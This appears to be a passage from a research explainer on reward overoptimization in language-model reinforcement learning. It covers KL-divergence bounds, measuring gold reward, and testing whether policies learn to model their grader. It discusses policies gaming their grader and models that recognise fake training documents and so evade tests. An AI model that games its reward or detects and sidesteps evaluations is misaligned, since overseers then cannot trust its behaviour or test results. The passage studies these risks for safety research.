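| 1% | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 100% | 6.9 |

The figures assume that exactly 1 in 1,000 answers contained the mistake at first. If the mistake was rarer, the minimum is higher. The limit applies to any optimizer, including one that reasons about its grader.

Reinforcement learning often moves a policy more than 6.9 nats, though, which is too far for the guarantee to hold, and even 1% may be far too much for a catastrophic mistake. The guarantee also depends on people recognizing the mistake when they see it. The inspection covers only the policy that wrote the answers, so a developer who switches to a larger policy has to repeat the inspection.

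### What researchers would need to measure

To predict the effect of a larger budget, researchers need to measure gold reward well past its peak, for several proxy sizes and with repeated runs. To predict the effect of a larger policy, they need to train policies of at least three or four sizes against the same proxy, compare them at equal KL, and check how accurate the proxy is on each policy's own answers.

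Researchers could track search efficiency fairly easily by recording the proxy score at each KL divergence and dividing the gain by the maximum that exponential tilting would achieve at the same divergence. They can estimate that maximum by reweighting a large sample of the starting policy's answers. If a new algorithm gets closer to the maximum than the old one, an onset measured in nats with the old algorithm is no longer a safe guide for the new one.

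Predicting whether a policy will learn to model its grader is harder. It would require tests at many points in training, on several model families, and measurements of KL and gold reward. Knowing why the tendency grows would also help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common during reinforcement learning.

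The tests may also stop working. One of the researchers, replying to a comment on their post, expected that training on fake documents might fail with more capable models, which could notice that the information is false. A small gap might then mean only that the model didn't believe the documents.
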